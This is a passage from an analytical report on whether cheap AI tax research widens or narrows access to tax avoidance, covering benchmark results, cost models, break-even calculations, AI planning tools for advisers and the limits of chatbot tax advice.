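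### Have newer models become better checkers?

Models have become much better at applying tax rules. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models calculated fewer than a third of a set of simplified federal tax returns correctly. *TaxLab*, a newer and broader test from Columbia University's DAPLab, uses 55 invented taxpayers and makes the model ask a simulated client for missing information. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly.

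Research on corporate tax is closer to the work of a shelter designer. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* of September 2026 tests it with 193 questions written by tax professionals. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, earned 77.64% of the available credit, but only 49.22% of its answers were fully correct. On one sample question, about how two states treat a tax credit, 12 of 18 models scored zero because they left out an essential point.

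Scores on short questions have risen much less. On Vals AI's *TaxEval*, o1 scored 74.28% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.96%. The company has retired the test because newer models no longer score much higher, so it cannot measure how far the best ones have advanced.

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether models notice contradictions inserted into simple tax cases, such as a statement that a couple files both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on the original cases gave the original answer 63–76% of the time, without indicating that anything was wrong. The same models caught 75–83% of the contradictions when asked only to check the facts. Running this check alongside the calculation lowered accuracy on cases without contradictions by at most about five percentage points.

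A user can therefore get better checking by asking for it in a separate request. But a legal flaw in a five-step scheme is far harder to spot than two conflicting sentences. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues specifically asked their models to check the schemes, the models still approved many of the flawed ones.

High scores can also mislead. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reasoners or Translators?* that models had partly memorised a popular set of tax cases. Performance was also unstable when the researchers changed the numbers in the cases or the law. This is a serious weakness for finding loopholes, because undiscovered ones are most likely to be in newly amended law. Results were more reliable when a model only translated the facts into formal logic and an ordinary program applied the rules. However, people had to program the tax rules first, which would be an enormous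 job for the whole tax code.

Newer models would probably reject more of the sabotaged schemes, but the published Shelter Check scores only cover models up to the first half of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the full test, because the researchers released only five of the 36 schemes. They withheld the other 31 to keep them out of future training data and away from people who design avoidance schemes, but shared all 36 with IRS researchers.

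### Does a model know what a court will accept?

A model that reads only the wording of the law can approve a scheme that the authorities reject. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models whether it was correct, on the law and facts provided, that each of the 36 original schemes met its goals. Without the expert's argument, o3's answer was yes for 26 schemes, Claude Sonnet 4's for 22 and Gemini's for 31. The IRS has formally condemned 29 of the 36 as abusive. The question didn't cover whether the IRS would accept a scheme, so a taxpayer who took a yes to mean the scheme was safe would be making an expensive mistake.

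The closest thing to a test of current models is the part of Vals AI's benchmark that covers disputes and precedent, including audits, penalties and which rulings apply to a case. The top score on this part, one of the benchmark's two hardest, is 71.08%. But its questions have answers that experts could write down in advance. A new scheme has no such answer until a court rules, and judges may disagree, as they did over Liberty Global. Developers therefore have far less to train a model on, and users have little to check its answers against.

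The outcome also depends on facts outside the text, such as why the client did the deal and whether it could have made a profit. A human adviser can question the client, notice an implausible explanation and change the plan. A model could ask some of the same questions, but it would still have to rely on what the client told it.

### How much does a workable scheme now cost to find?

Each Shelter Check scheme took at least nine expert hours, or $9,000 at $1,000 an hour. By comparison, Vals AI reports that a research question costs an average of $13.18 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $0.32 with Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth most accurate model.

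The estimate below assumes that drafting or screening a scheme costs as much as one of those questions at the higher price. It uses o1-preview's success rate for drafting, so 11 of every 36 drafts work. It uses o3's error rates for screening, so 19 of the 36 go on to an expert. It also assumes that the expert needs two hours to examine each draft, which is a guess because the researchers report only that grading required "time-consuming legal research".

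| Method | Cost of 36 drafts | Cost per workable scheme | Saving against $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, nobody checks | 36 × $13.18 = $474 | $43 | 99.5% |
| Model drafts, expert examines all 36 | $474 + 36 × $2,000 = $72,474 | $6,600 | 27% |
| Model drafts and screens, expert examines 19 | $949 + 19 × $2,000 = $38,949 | $3,500 | 61% |

The $43 is misleading on its own, because the user would have 36 drafts without knowing which 11 work. When an expert checks them, the expert's time accounts for nearly all the cost. Switching to the $0.32 model would save only about $42 per workable scheme in the second row.

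Several of these assumptions could be far out:

- **The expert's time.** If examining a draft takes more than about two and three-quarter hours, the method in the second row costs more than $9,000. With screening, the limit is about five hours.
- **The human benchmark.** The nine hours went on reconstructing known schemes. Inventing one probably takes longer, and KPMG's reviews alone could last six months, so the true saving may be larger.
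- **The success rate.** It would be lower if nobody had chosen the relevant law in advance. A firm could make up for that with volume, since a thousand extra attempts would cost $13,180 at the higher price and $320 at the lower one.
- **Novelty.** Only one of the 72 schemes in the experiment appeared to be new. At two hours each, examining all 72 would cost $144,000, compared with $949 for the drafts. With a single success, the real rate could be several times higher or lower.

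Better models should raise the success rate, but even if every draft worked, a client who wanted an expert to confirm it would still pay about $2,000. The model accounts for a small and shrinking share of that bill. On Vals AI's short tax questions, GLM 5.3 Flash, a 2026 model, scored slightly higher than o1. It used about three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, but each token cost about a hundredth as much.

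### Why weak checking favours people who can pay experts

An expert's examination costs roughly the same whether the scheme saves $2,000 or $2 million. On the estimate above, a checked scheme costs $3,500 to find. That is about 2.5% of the $142,800 saving in the trust fund example, but more than the benefit to someone who hopes to save $2,000.

The person with $2,000 at stake can still use the model's unchecked suggestions, but then faces a roughly even chance that an approved scheme doesn't work. The opinion article *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026) describes accountants who now have to correct AI-generated falsehoods before they draw an audit, a safeguard that people who rely on the model alone don't have.

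Making models better at checking their own schemes would narrow this gap more than any further fall in the price of drafting. If a model could reject broken schemes as reliably as an expert, the saver with $2,000 at stake could get nearly the same screening as a millionaire for a few dollars. The 2026 results suggest some progress, but a model that gets fewer than half of its research answers fully right is still a risky substitute for a tax lawyer.

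Users could also share the cost of an expert. A promoter who paid $3,500 for one checked scheme and sold it to 100 people would need to recover only $35 from each. But like the British contractors, the buyers would be unable to tell whether anyone had properly examined the scheme.

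## If discovery costs almost nothing, which costs still decide who benefits?

A taxpayer who finds a loophole for free still has to set up the strategy, pay the people who run it and accept the risk of losing in court. Some of these costs are the same whether the strategy shelters $20,000 of income or $20 million, so they exclude anyone with less than a certain amount to shelter. A simple model shows how far free discovery would lower that minimum, and where something other than cost keeps people out.

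### The break-even size

Suppose a strategy shelters an amount of income *A* from tax at rate *t*. Let:

- *c* be the chance that the tax agency challenges the strategy and wins
- *s* be the penalty, as a share of the unpaid tax
- *f* be the seller's fee, as a share of the sheltered income
- *I* be the implementation cost, including defence in an audit
- *D* be the discovery cost, which *N* users share equally

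A user who escapes or wins a challenge keeps the whole tax saving. A user who loses repays it with the penalty on top. On average:

expected gain = A × t × (1 − c(1 + s)) − A × f − I − D/N

The break-even size is the value of *A* that makes this gain zero:

break-even size = (I + D/N) / (t(1 − c(1 + s)) − f)

The top of the fraction contains the costs that do not grow with the user's income. The bottom is what the user expects to keep from each sheltered dollar.

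To illustrate, take the top US income tax rate of 37%, a 20% chance of losing, a 20% penalty and a 2% fee. The user then expects to keep about 26 cents of each sheltered dollar:

0.37 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.2) − 0.02 = 0.2612

The table applies this figure to three sets of fixed costs and shows the expected gain for users of three sizes. A dash means the strategy would lose money.

| Fixed costs per user | Break-even size | Gain on $50,000 | Gain on $1 million | Gain on $20 million |
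|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery $250,000, implementation $150,000 | $1.53 million | – | – | $4.82 million |
| Discovery free, implementation $150,000 | $574,000 | – | $111,000 | $5.07 million |
| Discovery free, implementation $5,000 | $19,000 | $8,000 | $256,000 | $5.22 million |

Free discovery cuts the break-even size by more than 60%, from $1.53 million to $574,000. The strategy becomes worthwhile for people who have between those two amounts to shelter, such as the owner of a successful car dealership. But few people have $574,000 of income in a year, let alone that much to shelter. The gain for the person with $20 million rises by only about 5%. People with ordinary incomes benefit only when implementation becomes cheap too.

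Even then, the costs that grow with income can keep people out. Someone in the 22% bracket would keep about 15 cents of each sheltered dollar and would have to shelter $34,000 to break even on the cheapest version in the table. That is more than half the salary of a teacher earning $60,000. If the fee were 18%, as in the British loan schemes, the same person would lose money no matter how much they sheltered, because the fee alone would exceed the expected tax saving of 16.7 cents per dollar.

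The risk of losing works the same way. Raising *c* from 20% to 50% halves what a top-rate user keeps, which doubles the break-even size. If *c* is above about 79%, no one gains from the strategy.

The number of users also matters. A discovery cost of $250,000 per client could mean that 20 clients are sharing a $5 million design bill. A promoter who found 1,000 clients would cut that to $5,000 each without AI. Mass marketing could therefore already do much of what cheap discovery does. AI could also make it possible to design a scheme for a single client at a price that once required hundreds of buyers.

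*Marketed tax avoidance* (2023), a theoretical paper that models sellers as well as buyers, also finds an income threshold below which nobody avoids tax and above which everyone avoids as much as possible. Its formula doesn't account for the many real taxpayers who never hear of a strategy that would save them money, or the many others who have no income that it could shelter.

### Do people miss savings because they don't know about them?

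Companies often fail to claim tax savings, even when the saving is lawful and the government provides a form for claiming it. *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) studied American companies that made a loss after paying tax on earlier profits. Under the rules of the time, such a company could deduct the loss from its past profits and get an immediate refund, or save it to deduct from future profits.

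The refund was usually the better choice. At a 35% tax rate, a $100 loss produced a refund of $35. A company that waited two years to deduct the same loss got a benefit with a present value of $30.60 at a 7% discount rate, and a company that went out of business before deducting it got nothing. When Zwick followed companies for ten years after a loss, the refund was worth more in 79% of cases.

In 1.2 million cases between 1998 and 2011 in which a company was eligible for a tax refund, only 37% claimed it. They received $187 billion of the $357 billion available. The cost of filing does not explain the rest, since filing cost most companies between $40 and $3,000, while small and medium-sized companies left about half of the refunds worth more than $10,000 unclaimed. Companies could give up the refund by ticking a box on their tax return, but only 30% of those that failed to claim had done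 so. Many of the others had probably never considered whether to claim.

Whether a small company claimed the refund depended partly on who prepared its return. To separate the preparer's influence from the company's, Zwick looked at companies that changed preparers, including cases where the old one had died or moved away. A certified public accountant was 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund for a client than a preparer without a professional licence. Preparers whose other clients were large companies also claimed it more often. For the largest companies, the preparer made no difference, presumably because they all had good advice already.

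Tax knowledge thus spreads from person to person, and a small company is limited to what its accountant knows. The British loan schemes also spread this way, often for a referral fee. A chatbot could tell a small builder about a refund that the builder's accountant had never mentioned, and it wouldn't collect a referral fee.

Cheap discovery would make less difference than the 37% figure suggests, for two reasons. First, better advice closed only a small part of the gap. An accountant's clients were 6.8 points more likely to claim, but most of them still didn't. Second, the largest companies, which had excellent advice, claimed only about half the time. Some of them had good reasons not to claim. The corporate alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that limited the benefit of deductions, made the refund less attractive, and some companies seem to have feared that a claim would bring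 an expensive audit.

The other reason is that the largest 2% of companies accounted for 84% of the dollar value of all available refunds. If every smaller company had claimed everything it was entitled to, their refunds would have totaled about $57 billion, compared with about $300 billion for the top 2%. Spreading knowledge would have helped many small companies, but most of the money would still have gone to the largest ones.

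Congress offered these refunds openly, so the comparison with loopholes is imperfect. A loophole has no form or official instructions, and the people who know about it may be trying to keep it quiet, so ignorance is probably a bigger obstacle there. But a company that finds a loophole also has to pay for much more than two hours of an accountant's time.

### The advantage of income that can wait

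An employer reports each worker's earnings to the tax agency and usually withholds the tax, so workers have little they can rearrange to lower their tax. But a business owner can often decide when to take profits out of the company, and an investor can decide when to sell.

*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference for the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. It matches the list to tax returns and counts each person's share of company profits as income, whether or not the company paid it out. If a founder owns a tenth of a company that earns $1 billion and pays no dividend, the paper counts $100 million as the founder's income, although the founder's tax return may show none of it. It also counts a tenth of the company's corporate tax as the founder's tax.

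On this measure, the top 400 paid 24% of their income in all taxes in 2018–2020, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for the people with the highest earnings from work. The last two groups differ mainly in how much they earn. The gap between the top 400 and the top earners has more to do with which kinds of income appear on a tax return. Nearly all of the top earners' income was taxable on their personal returns, compared with about a third for the 100 richest people.

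Balkir and colleagues give two main reasons. Private corporations owned by the top 400 paid out less than 10% of their profits as dividends, so most of the profit never reached the owners' tax returns. Other businesses, such as partnerships, pass all their profits to the owners for tax purposes. Together they reported a tax loss while their accounts showed a profit, because the law lets them deduct some costs faster than they arise.

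*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) uses company filings to estimate how much tax the state's richest residents paid. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, owed no California income tax on their wealth in Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they sold no shares, took no pay and received no dividends. Across all the state's billionaires, California income tax came to about 0.2% of their wealth a year.

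This method required no discovery, since it is well known that an investor who doesn't sell owes no tax on the gain. Waiting also costs nothing, so *D* and *I* in the model are already close to zero. The method is still useless to a nurse, because she can't postpone her salary.

Similarly, wealthy Europeans often own their shares through a personal holding company, which receives the dividends and keeps them out of the owner's personal income. The United States has heavily penalised this arrangement since the 1930s. World Inequality Report's *Global Taxation of Multi-Millionaires* puts the income tax rate of French and Dutch billionaires near zero as a result. In France in 2016, the total tax rate rose to 46% for the richest 0.1% of households, then fell to 26% for the richest 0.0002%, according to the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute. Tippet and Zucman (2026),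 in *Taxing Extreme Wealth in the United Kingdom*, report low effective rates for the super-rich in Britain too. Holding companies are well known and any competent accountant can set one up, but an employee who lives on wages has nothing to put in one.

#### How solid are the billionaire figures?

Other economists dispute these estimates. Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) reproduces the summary of Splinter's critique. He starts from the same estimates but finds that the top 400 pay a rate 13 percentage points *above* the overall rate. One correction accounts for families, because Forbes may list a fortune under one name when several relatives own it and file separate returns. Counting the whole fortune but only one person's taxes makes the rate look too low. He also removes income he thinks was counted twice and adds taxes he thinks were left out.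 The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that the low estimates rest on flawed methods and that the American tax system remains highly progressive.

Balkir and colleagues tried several other methods, which gave rates between 21.7% and 26.4%, but these results do not settle an argument about definitions. Saez, who is part of that argument, also gave unpaid advice to the campaign for a one-off tax on California's billionaires.

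Owners' control over when their income is taxed matters more than the average tax rate in determining who can use a loophole. Splinter's corrections raise the estimate of what billionaires pay, though he accepts that rates may be lower among people with the very highest wealth. Whichever estimate is right, salaried workers still can't postpone their pay to delay the tax on it.

#### What this does to the break-even size

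In the model, *A* is the income that a taxpayer can rearrange, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose two neighbours each make $200,000 a year, pay a top rate of 24% and get the same advice. One is a doctor with a hospital salary of $190,000 who could shelter only her $10,000 of investment income. The other is a dentist who owns her practice and could shelter $100,000 of its profit. If discovery is free and the risk and fee are the same as before, each keeps about 16 cents of every sheltered dollar, before an implementation cost of $5,000. After that cost, the dentist would gain about $11,200 and the doctor would lose about $3,400.

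People with salaries can sometimes get round this. The British contractors and the clients of AQR's Delphi Plus fund tried to, but the providers charged both groups a lot for the service.

Cheap discovery therefore seems likely to matter least to the richest owners, who already have a simple method that works, and to most employees, who have little income they can move. The biggest change would be for people in between, such as dentists with their own practices, landlords, and owners of medium-sized companies. They have income they can move but have lacked either the advice or the scale to do it.

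### Who keeps the saving when anyone can copy the idea?

Suppose the owner of the car dealership can shelter $1 million and expects to save $281,200 in tax. Implementation costs $150,000, which leaves $131,200 before the seller's fee. A seller with no rivals could charge almost all of that. If other firms offer the same strategy for 2% of the sheltered amount, or $20,000, the owner keeps $111,200. Copying moves most of the gain from the seller to the user, but the government loses the same amount either way.

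In most industries, an inventor can get a patent and stop others from using the invention. People could also patent tax strategies in the United States until the America Invents Act of 2011. USPTO's *Tax Strategies Deemed to Be Within the Prior Art*, a set of training examples for staff at the US patent office, shows how the ban works. To be patented, an invention must be new compared with the "prior art", meaning what people already know. Under the Act, any strategy for reducing, avoiding or deferring tax is "deemed insufficient to differentiate a claimed invention from the prior art", even if nobody has thought of it before.

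The bar covers state, local and foreign taxes as well as federal ones. It does not cover software that only prepares tax returns, or ordinary financial software such as a payroll program that calculates tax but is not designed to reduce it.

One of the examples, which resembles the AI tools now in prospect, is a program that works out the taxable income of every company in a multinational group, looks for transactions between them that would lower the group's worldwide tax, and carries them out. The USPTO tells examiners to split the claim, so that gathering data and calculating the tax can count towards a patent if that step is new, but finding the transactions and routing money through them cannot. A firm that built a loophole-finding AI might therefore protect some of the engineering, but it could not use a patent to stop a rival from selling the loopholes.

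Fees fall when buyers can tell that a cheaper product is just as good. In tax, that usually requires either that the authorities have accepted the technique or that the buyer employs someone who can check it. Legal freedom to copy a technique is not enough to lower fees, as the crowded market in British loan schemes showed.

Richer buyers tend to pay less for each dollar of tax they avoid. In *Marketed tax avoidance*, this holds if tax rates rise with income. The British loan schemes fit this pattern, since fees took a larger share of the tax saving from contractors on lower incomes.

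In the same model, tougher enforcement may reduce avoidance less than governments hope because sellers can cut their prices to keep their customers. Suppose a promoter charges 20% of the sheltered income and the chance of losing is 20%. A top-rate client with no other costs keeps 8.1 cents on the dollar. If the chance of losing rises to 30%, the client's share falls to 3.7 cents, but the promoter can restore it by cutting the fee to 15.6%. The strategy then stays on the market, and the promoter bears the cost of the extra enforcement. A promoter already charging close to cost can't make that cut.

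Free ideas can also raise the price of whatever else a strategy requires. If hundreds of people know a strategy that needs a friendly bank or a tax-exempt partner, they will compete for the few that are willing. Such banks and partners were already scarce for BLIPS and SC2. Whoever supplies what is still scarce can then charge more, so some of the money that once paid for discovery moves into *I*.

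### Why secrecy pays

Since a seller cannot patent a tax strategy, the main protection left is the kind of secrecy KPMG relied on. That secrecy also delays the government's reaction.

*Shelter Check* describes a strategy that PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) sold to American companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries. Bringing the cash home as a dividend would have triggered a large tax bill. So would using it to buy American shares, because the law taxed the parent on the "basis" of such shares, which is normally what the buyer paid for them. PwC found a 1974 IRS ruling which held that when a company pays for another company's shares by issuing its own, its basis in the shares it receives is zero. The strategy had three steps:

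1. The American parent sets up a new American subsidiary.
2. The foreign subsidiary gives the new company its cash, together with some of its own newly issued shares, and receives shares in the new company.
3. Under the 1974 ruling, the foreign subsidiary's basis in those shares is supposedly zero, so the taxable amount is zero as well.

The cash was now in the United States. The ruling had looked harmless, since a low basis normally increases the tax owed when the shares are sold. The IRS left it in place for more than thirty years and revoked it in 2006, after PwC's strategy came to light. As long as few people knew about the strategy, the IRS had no reason to look at the ruling again.

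A hypothetical comparison shows why a small group can gain so much from a secret strategy. Suppose five clients each use one to shelter $20 million a year from a 37% tax, and it stays secret for ten years. The Treasury loses $37 million a year, or $370 million in total. If 50,000 people instead each use a public strategy to shelter $20,000, the Treasury loses the same $370 million in the first year, notices, and closes the loophole. Each of the five clients has saved $74 million before costs, while each of the 50,000 has saved $7,400.

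This is worse for people who start late. If a strategy costs $150,000 to set up and shelters $200,000 a year, the expected gain is about $52,000 a year, so recovering the setup cost takes almost three years. Someone who starts ten years before the loophole closes comes out about $372,000 ahead, while someone who starts in the final year, perhaps after reading about it, loses about $98,000.

Wide use also raises *c*, the chance of losing. If many similar returns raise *c* from 20% to 60%, a top-rate user keeps about 8 cents of each sheltered dollar instead of 26.

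American rules make it harder for advisers to sell secret tax strategies. A client generally has to report a transaction to the IRS if the adviser asks the client to keep the strategy confidential or promises to refund part of the fee if it fails. But these rules are aimed at sales. A company that finds a loophole with its own staff and AI hasn't told anyone else about it, so it needs no confidentiality agreement.

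Schemes made for one client have escaped other rules too. projectfinance.law's *IRS Moves Against "Tax Products"* describes rules from 2000 that made promoters register corporate tax shelters before offering them. Unless a scheme was already on the IRS's list, promoters had to register it only if they expected to offer it to more than one company. This made sense when schemes cost so much to design that promoters had to sell each one repeatedly. If AI can produce a different scheme for every client at little cost, a rule based on repeated sales will miss more of them.

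#### When a public strategy survives

A tax strategy can survive publicity, for instance if a court upholds it. *Shelter Check* describes how the owners of exporting businesses combined two tax breaks that Congress created more than twenty years apart. One exempted certain export companies from tax on their commissions. The other let people hold investments in a Roth IRA, a retirement account whose growth and withdrawals are tax-free. The owners had their retirement accounts own the export companies, and their businesses paid those companies deductible commissions. This moved profit into the accounts without the usual tax or contribution limits. In 2017 an appeals court allowed the arrangement in *Summa Holdings*, because Congress had enacted both provisions. After a decision like that, a taxpayer in the same position can copy the strategy openly, and stopping it generally takes a new law.

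A loophole can also survive because its users gain political support. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, a loophole that nobody closes or approves can slowly become normal practice, and Congress or the IRS sometimes legalises it afterwards because its users have organised and lobbied. Wide use can therefore protect a loophole as well as attract closure, and which effect is stronger probably depends on who the users are. The British contractors had sympathetic MPs and eventually won a discount, but they did not get the tax break.

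### Will the powerful get there first?

In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (Harvard Kennedy School Magazine, 2023), Schneier argues that whom AI works for matters more than what it can do. He expects the AI that finds new loopholes to belong to a multinational financial company and serve its clients, and he writes that for now AI "makes the powerful even more powerful". But he does not regard the outcome as fixed, because the same AI could help to close loopholes.

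In *Shelter Check*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme give a more technical reason for the same fear. They suppose that American tax law consists of 100,000 separate statutes, rulings and cases, and that a loophole arises when two of them interact. A full search would then have to examine about five billion pairs. Large accounting and law firms can afford that much computing more easily than academics or the IRS can. To guard against firms searching with private tools, the researchers propose requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI, unless the tool was available to the general public.

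That exemption has become harder to defend. Two years later, the same researchers used o1-preview, a model OpenAI sold to ordinary subscribers, to find a new tax strategy. Their proposal would not have required anyone to report that strategy as an AI discovery. Their result also weakens the part of their argument that depends on private tools, because large firms no longer have a monopoly on capable models.

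The argument about computing is stronger. At 32 cents a question, the price Vals AI reports for one of the cheaper capable models, checking five billion pairs would cost $1.6 billion. If a simple filter could discard all but one pair in a thousand, the bill would fall to $1.6 million. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a dentist could not. The firm would also have experts to check the results and clients with enough income to use them. On this view, anyone could use cheap AI to get a few ideas, but only large firms could search systematically.

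The argument that cheap advice will instead make access more equal relies on evidence gathered for other purposes. Zwick was not studying AI, but he found that small companies lost money because they lacked knowledge that large ones had, and that better advice helped only the smaller ones. A survey of companies' tax compliance costs by the Tax Foundation, an American research group, found signs of economies of scale, which put smaller companies at a disadvantage. The sample was small and contained mostly large companies. If the pattern holds generally, cutting the fixed cost of dealing with tax law should help small companies most relative to their size. Automated tax-loss harvesting has already helped small savers in this way.

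The two sides disagree mainly about which costs AI will reduce. Schneier and Blair-Stanek and his colleagues are thinking of new loopholes, which are hard to find, need experts to check them and are worth keeping secret. The levelling argument works best for established tax breaks, where a person only has to learn that the saving exists and fill in a form. Cheap advice could spread those widely. It could spread new loopholes just as widely only if AI also cut the cost of checking and implementing them, and the government were slow to respond once thousands of people were using them.

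Even if almost all the people using a loophole had fairly ordinary means, more than half the money could still go to a few wealthy users. In the model's cheapest case, discovery is free and implementation costs $5,000. If 10,000 people each shelter $50,000 and 20 people each shelter $20 million, the 10,000 expect to gain about $81 million in total, and the 20 expect to gain about $104 million.

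## Who uses AI tax-planning tools, and for what?

The AI tax tools on sale in 2026 mostly apply established rules to one client's facts. Cheap advice of that kind could help many people, but users differ in the tools and expert help they have. Large firms and corporate tax departments have specialists who can check the software's output. Independent financial advisers can buy planning software for about $1,500 a year to use for their clients. Everyone else can ask a general chatbot, free or for around $20 a month, but has to judge the answer alone.

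### What Hazel does for a financial adviser

Hazel attracted more attention than any other planning tool in 2026. Its owner, Altruist, is a custodian that holds clients' investments and processes trades for independent financial advisers. Altruist launched Hazel as an assistant that takes meeting notes, drafts emails and answers questions about clients, at $60 a month or $600 a year per user (Altruist, 2025). The company announced a tax-planning feature on 10 February 2026.

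According to Altruist, Hazel reads a client's tax return, payslips, account statements and emails, along with the adviser's notes and records, and produces a personalised tax strategy within minutes. The adviser can ask how a bonus, a house sale or retirement would change the tax bill, and can export a report for the client.

Suppose a couple retire at 62 and have little taxable income until their pensions start. Their tax return shows they are in the 12% bracket, and their account statements show enough savings in a traditional retirement account that withdrawals will later push them into the 22% bracket. A planning tool could suggest moving $40,000 into a Roth account now. They would pay $4,800 in tax this year instead of $8,800 later, saving $4,000 before any investment growth. Congress openly allows this, and most advisers know about it. The software makes it easier for advisers to spot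 which clients the move would suit.

Hazel costs $1,500 a year with tax planning included, according to Metodo Viral's *Altruist surprises again*. That is $15 per client for an adviser with 100 clients. Comparable tax software costs $150 to $200 a month, or $1,800 to $2,400 a year.

When Altruist announced Hazel's tax feature, it said more than 1,000 wealth managers used Hazel. Its chief executive, Jason Wenk, said that 1,600 more advisory firms signed up in less than a month. That is about 7% of the 21,650 such firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission counts in the United States, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Altruist riding 140% growth trajectory in 'breakout' year, CEO says* (2026). A sign-up starts with a 15-day free trial, so the figure does not show how many firms went on to use the tax feature. Wenk also projected that about 20,000 new firms would join Hazel in 2026, nearly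 as many as exist in the United States, although some of Hazel's users are abroad.

Tax planning was already common among advisers. The trade column *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026) cites surveys in which 92% of advisers said they did some tax planning and more than half used Holistiplan, a program from 2019. Holistiplan summarises a tax return and projects the effect of a strategy the adviser chooses. Hazel and several new rivals also suggest strategies.

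According to the column, advisers are unlikely to welcome this. Many hesitate to recommend something if they couldn't answer a client's follow-up questions, so a cautious adviser would tend not to mention an unfamiliar loophole. Advisers who know tax well may already know everything the software suggests.

Hazel also helps only people who have an adviser, and advisers generally want clients with substantial savings. Robinhood's programme for referring customers to independent advisers, for example, has a $250,000 minimum.

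### Why brokerage shares fell

On the day Altruist announced its AI tax tool, Schwab's shares closed down 7.4%, LPL's 8.3% and Raymond James's 8.8%, according to iTiger's *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) reported that it was the worst day for all three since the previous April. In InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Neil Sipes attributed the fall to investors' fears that AI would push down advisory fees over time and that competition would take away any savings firms made from greater efficiency.

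*Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* makes a good case that investors misread the product. Altruist earns almost all its revenue from serving advisers, so it has little reason to sell a tool that would replace them. But it also competes with Schwab, LPL and Raymond James as a custodian, and the column suggests that investors had belatedly noticed its better technology. That would help explain why the competitors' shares did not recover quickly. When the column went to press, LPL's shares were down more than 22% since the morning of the launch.

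The fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence of whether AI will replace advisers. Experts interviewed for ThinkAdvisor's *Altruist's Big Reveal Sent Wealth Management Stocks Tumbling* (2026) mostly expected AI to change how advisers work without replacing them.

The sell-off did not show who would get the money. Ed Yardeni, a market strategist quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that many of the companies caught in it would use AI to raise their productivity and profits. Bill Harris, who runs the advisory firm Evergreen Wealth, expects clients to do better. In The Daily Upside's *Why Altruist's New AI Tax Tool Spooked Investors*, he predicted that the usual annual advisory fee of 1% of a client's assets "will erode".

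### What large firms can do with similar software

A sole practitioner can now buy software to do tax research that would once have required a large firm's library and staff. Blue J's *Simple, straightforward pricing* lists its AI tax research tool at $1,498 a year, about what a tax lawyer with a $1,000 hourly rate charges for an hour and a half. Subscribers can ask unlimited questions about federal, state and local tax, upload files, draft documents and see the sources for each answer.

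Companies' own tax departments can buy similar tools. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel plans for in-house tax and accounting teams* describes software that answers questions spanning several jurisdictions, drafts memos from a company's own documents and helps staff keep up with rule changes.

The large accounting firms also have AI systems for research and routine tax work. There is no public evidence that any of them has used one to design an avoidance strategy, but such evidence would be slow to appear. Outsiders learned how KPMG's idea bank worked only because Senate investigators subpoenaed the firm's files. A company that designed a scheme for its own use would have even less reason to disclose it.

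A research tool could help design tax schemes, even if its maker doesn't sell it for that. PwC's scheme for bringing home foreign cash depended on a new use of a 1974 ruling. A tax lawyer could ask a research system for old rulings with odd consequences and use them as starting points. Large firms then have an advantage because they employ people who can tell whether an idea works.

Those people do not always check. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report in which AI had invented quotations from a judge and references to nonexistent reports, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*.

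Large firms can also use AI to match known strategies to clients, which KPMG once did by searching its client records with ordinary software. Modern Wealth, an advisory firm with $17 billion in assets, uses OpenAI's technology to score its clients on gaps in their tax, estate and insurance planning. It sends those with low scores to in-house specialists, according to a news item alongside InvestmentNews' *Altruist's Hazel builds AI agent to create financial plans in minutes* (2026). This may only help more clients claim what the law allows them. But a promoter could use the same method to find every client with a large gain to shelter, so AI would make tax strategies cheaper to sell as well as to discover.

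### When the public asks a chatbot

Filing software takes users through a fixed series of questions and calculates the tax with rules that people have programmed. Companies such as Intuit and H&R Block have added AI assistants that explain the questions. With a general chatbot, users can ask about anything from a student loan to a complex trust scheme. An American tax return shows whether the filer paid someone to prepare it, but not whether they consulted a chatbot, so official statistics do not show how many people act on chatbot advice.

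Current models answer well enough to be convincing, but they still get many whole returns wrong on the TaxLab test. The simulated client in that test could supply whatever the model asked for, but real users may misunderstand the question or leave out a fact because they do not know it matters.

Checking an answer is also difficult. O'Bannon (2026) notes in *Opacity, Not Billing, Is the Real AI Risk Under Circular 230* that most general-purpose AI systems do not reliably show which statute, regulation or court decision supports an answer. Blue J's subscribers pay partly for these citations. Even with citations, someone without training might struggle to tell whether a ruling applies.

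Some of the resulting mistakes reach accountants, as Farris describes in an opinion article. The article is evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is.

Suppose a chatbot tells a salaried employee who works from home to deduct $6,000 of her rent as a home office. Federal law has not let employees do this since 2018. At a 22% rate, the mistake lowers her tax by $1,320. If the IRS finds it and treats it as careless, she repays the $1,320 and owes a 20% penalty of $264, plus interest. An accountant could correct the error in a few minutes, though may not be able to bill for the time, but someone who used the chatbot to avoid paying an accountant would not consult one.

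### Why a chatbot's answer gives little protection

Taxpayers can avoid many penalties by showing that they had reasonable cause for a mistake and acted in good faith. They often do so by pointing to professional advice. In *Neonatology Associates* (2000), the Tax Court set three conditions for this defence:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify relying on the advice.
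2. The taxpayer gave the adviser all the necessary information, and it was accurate.
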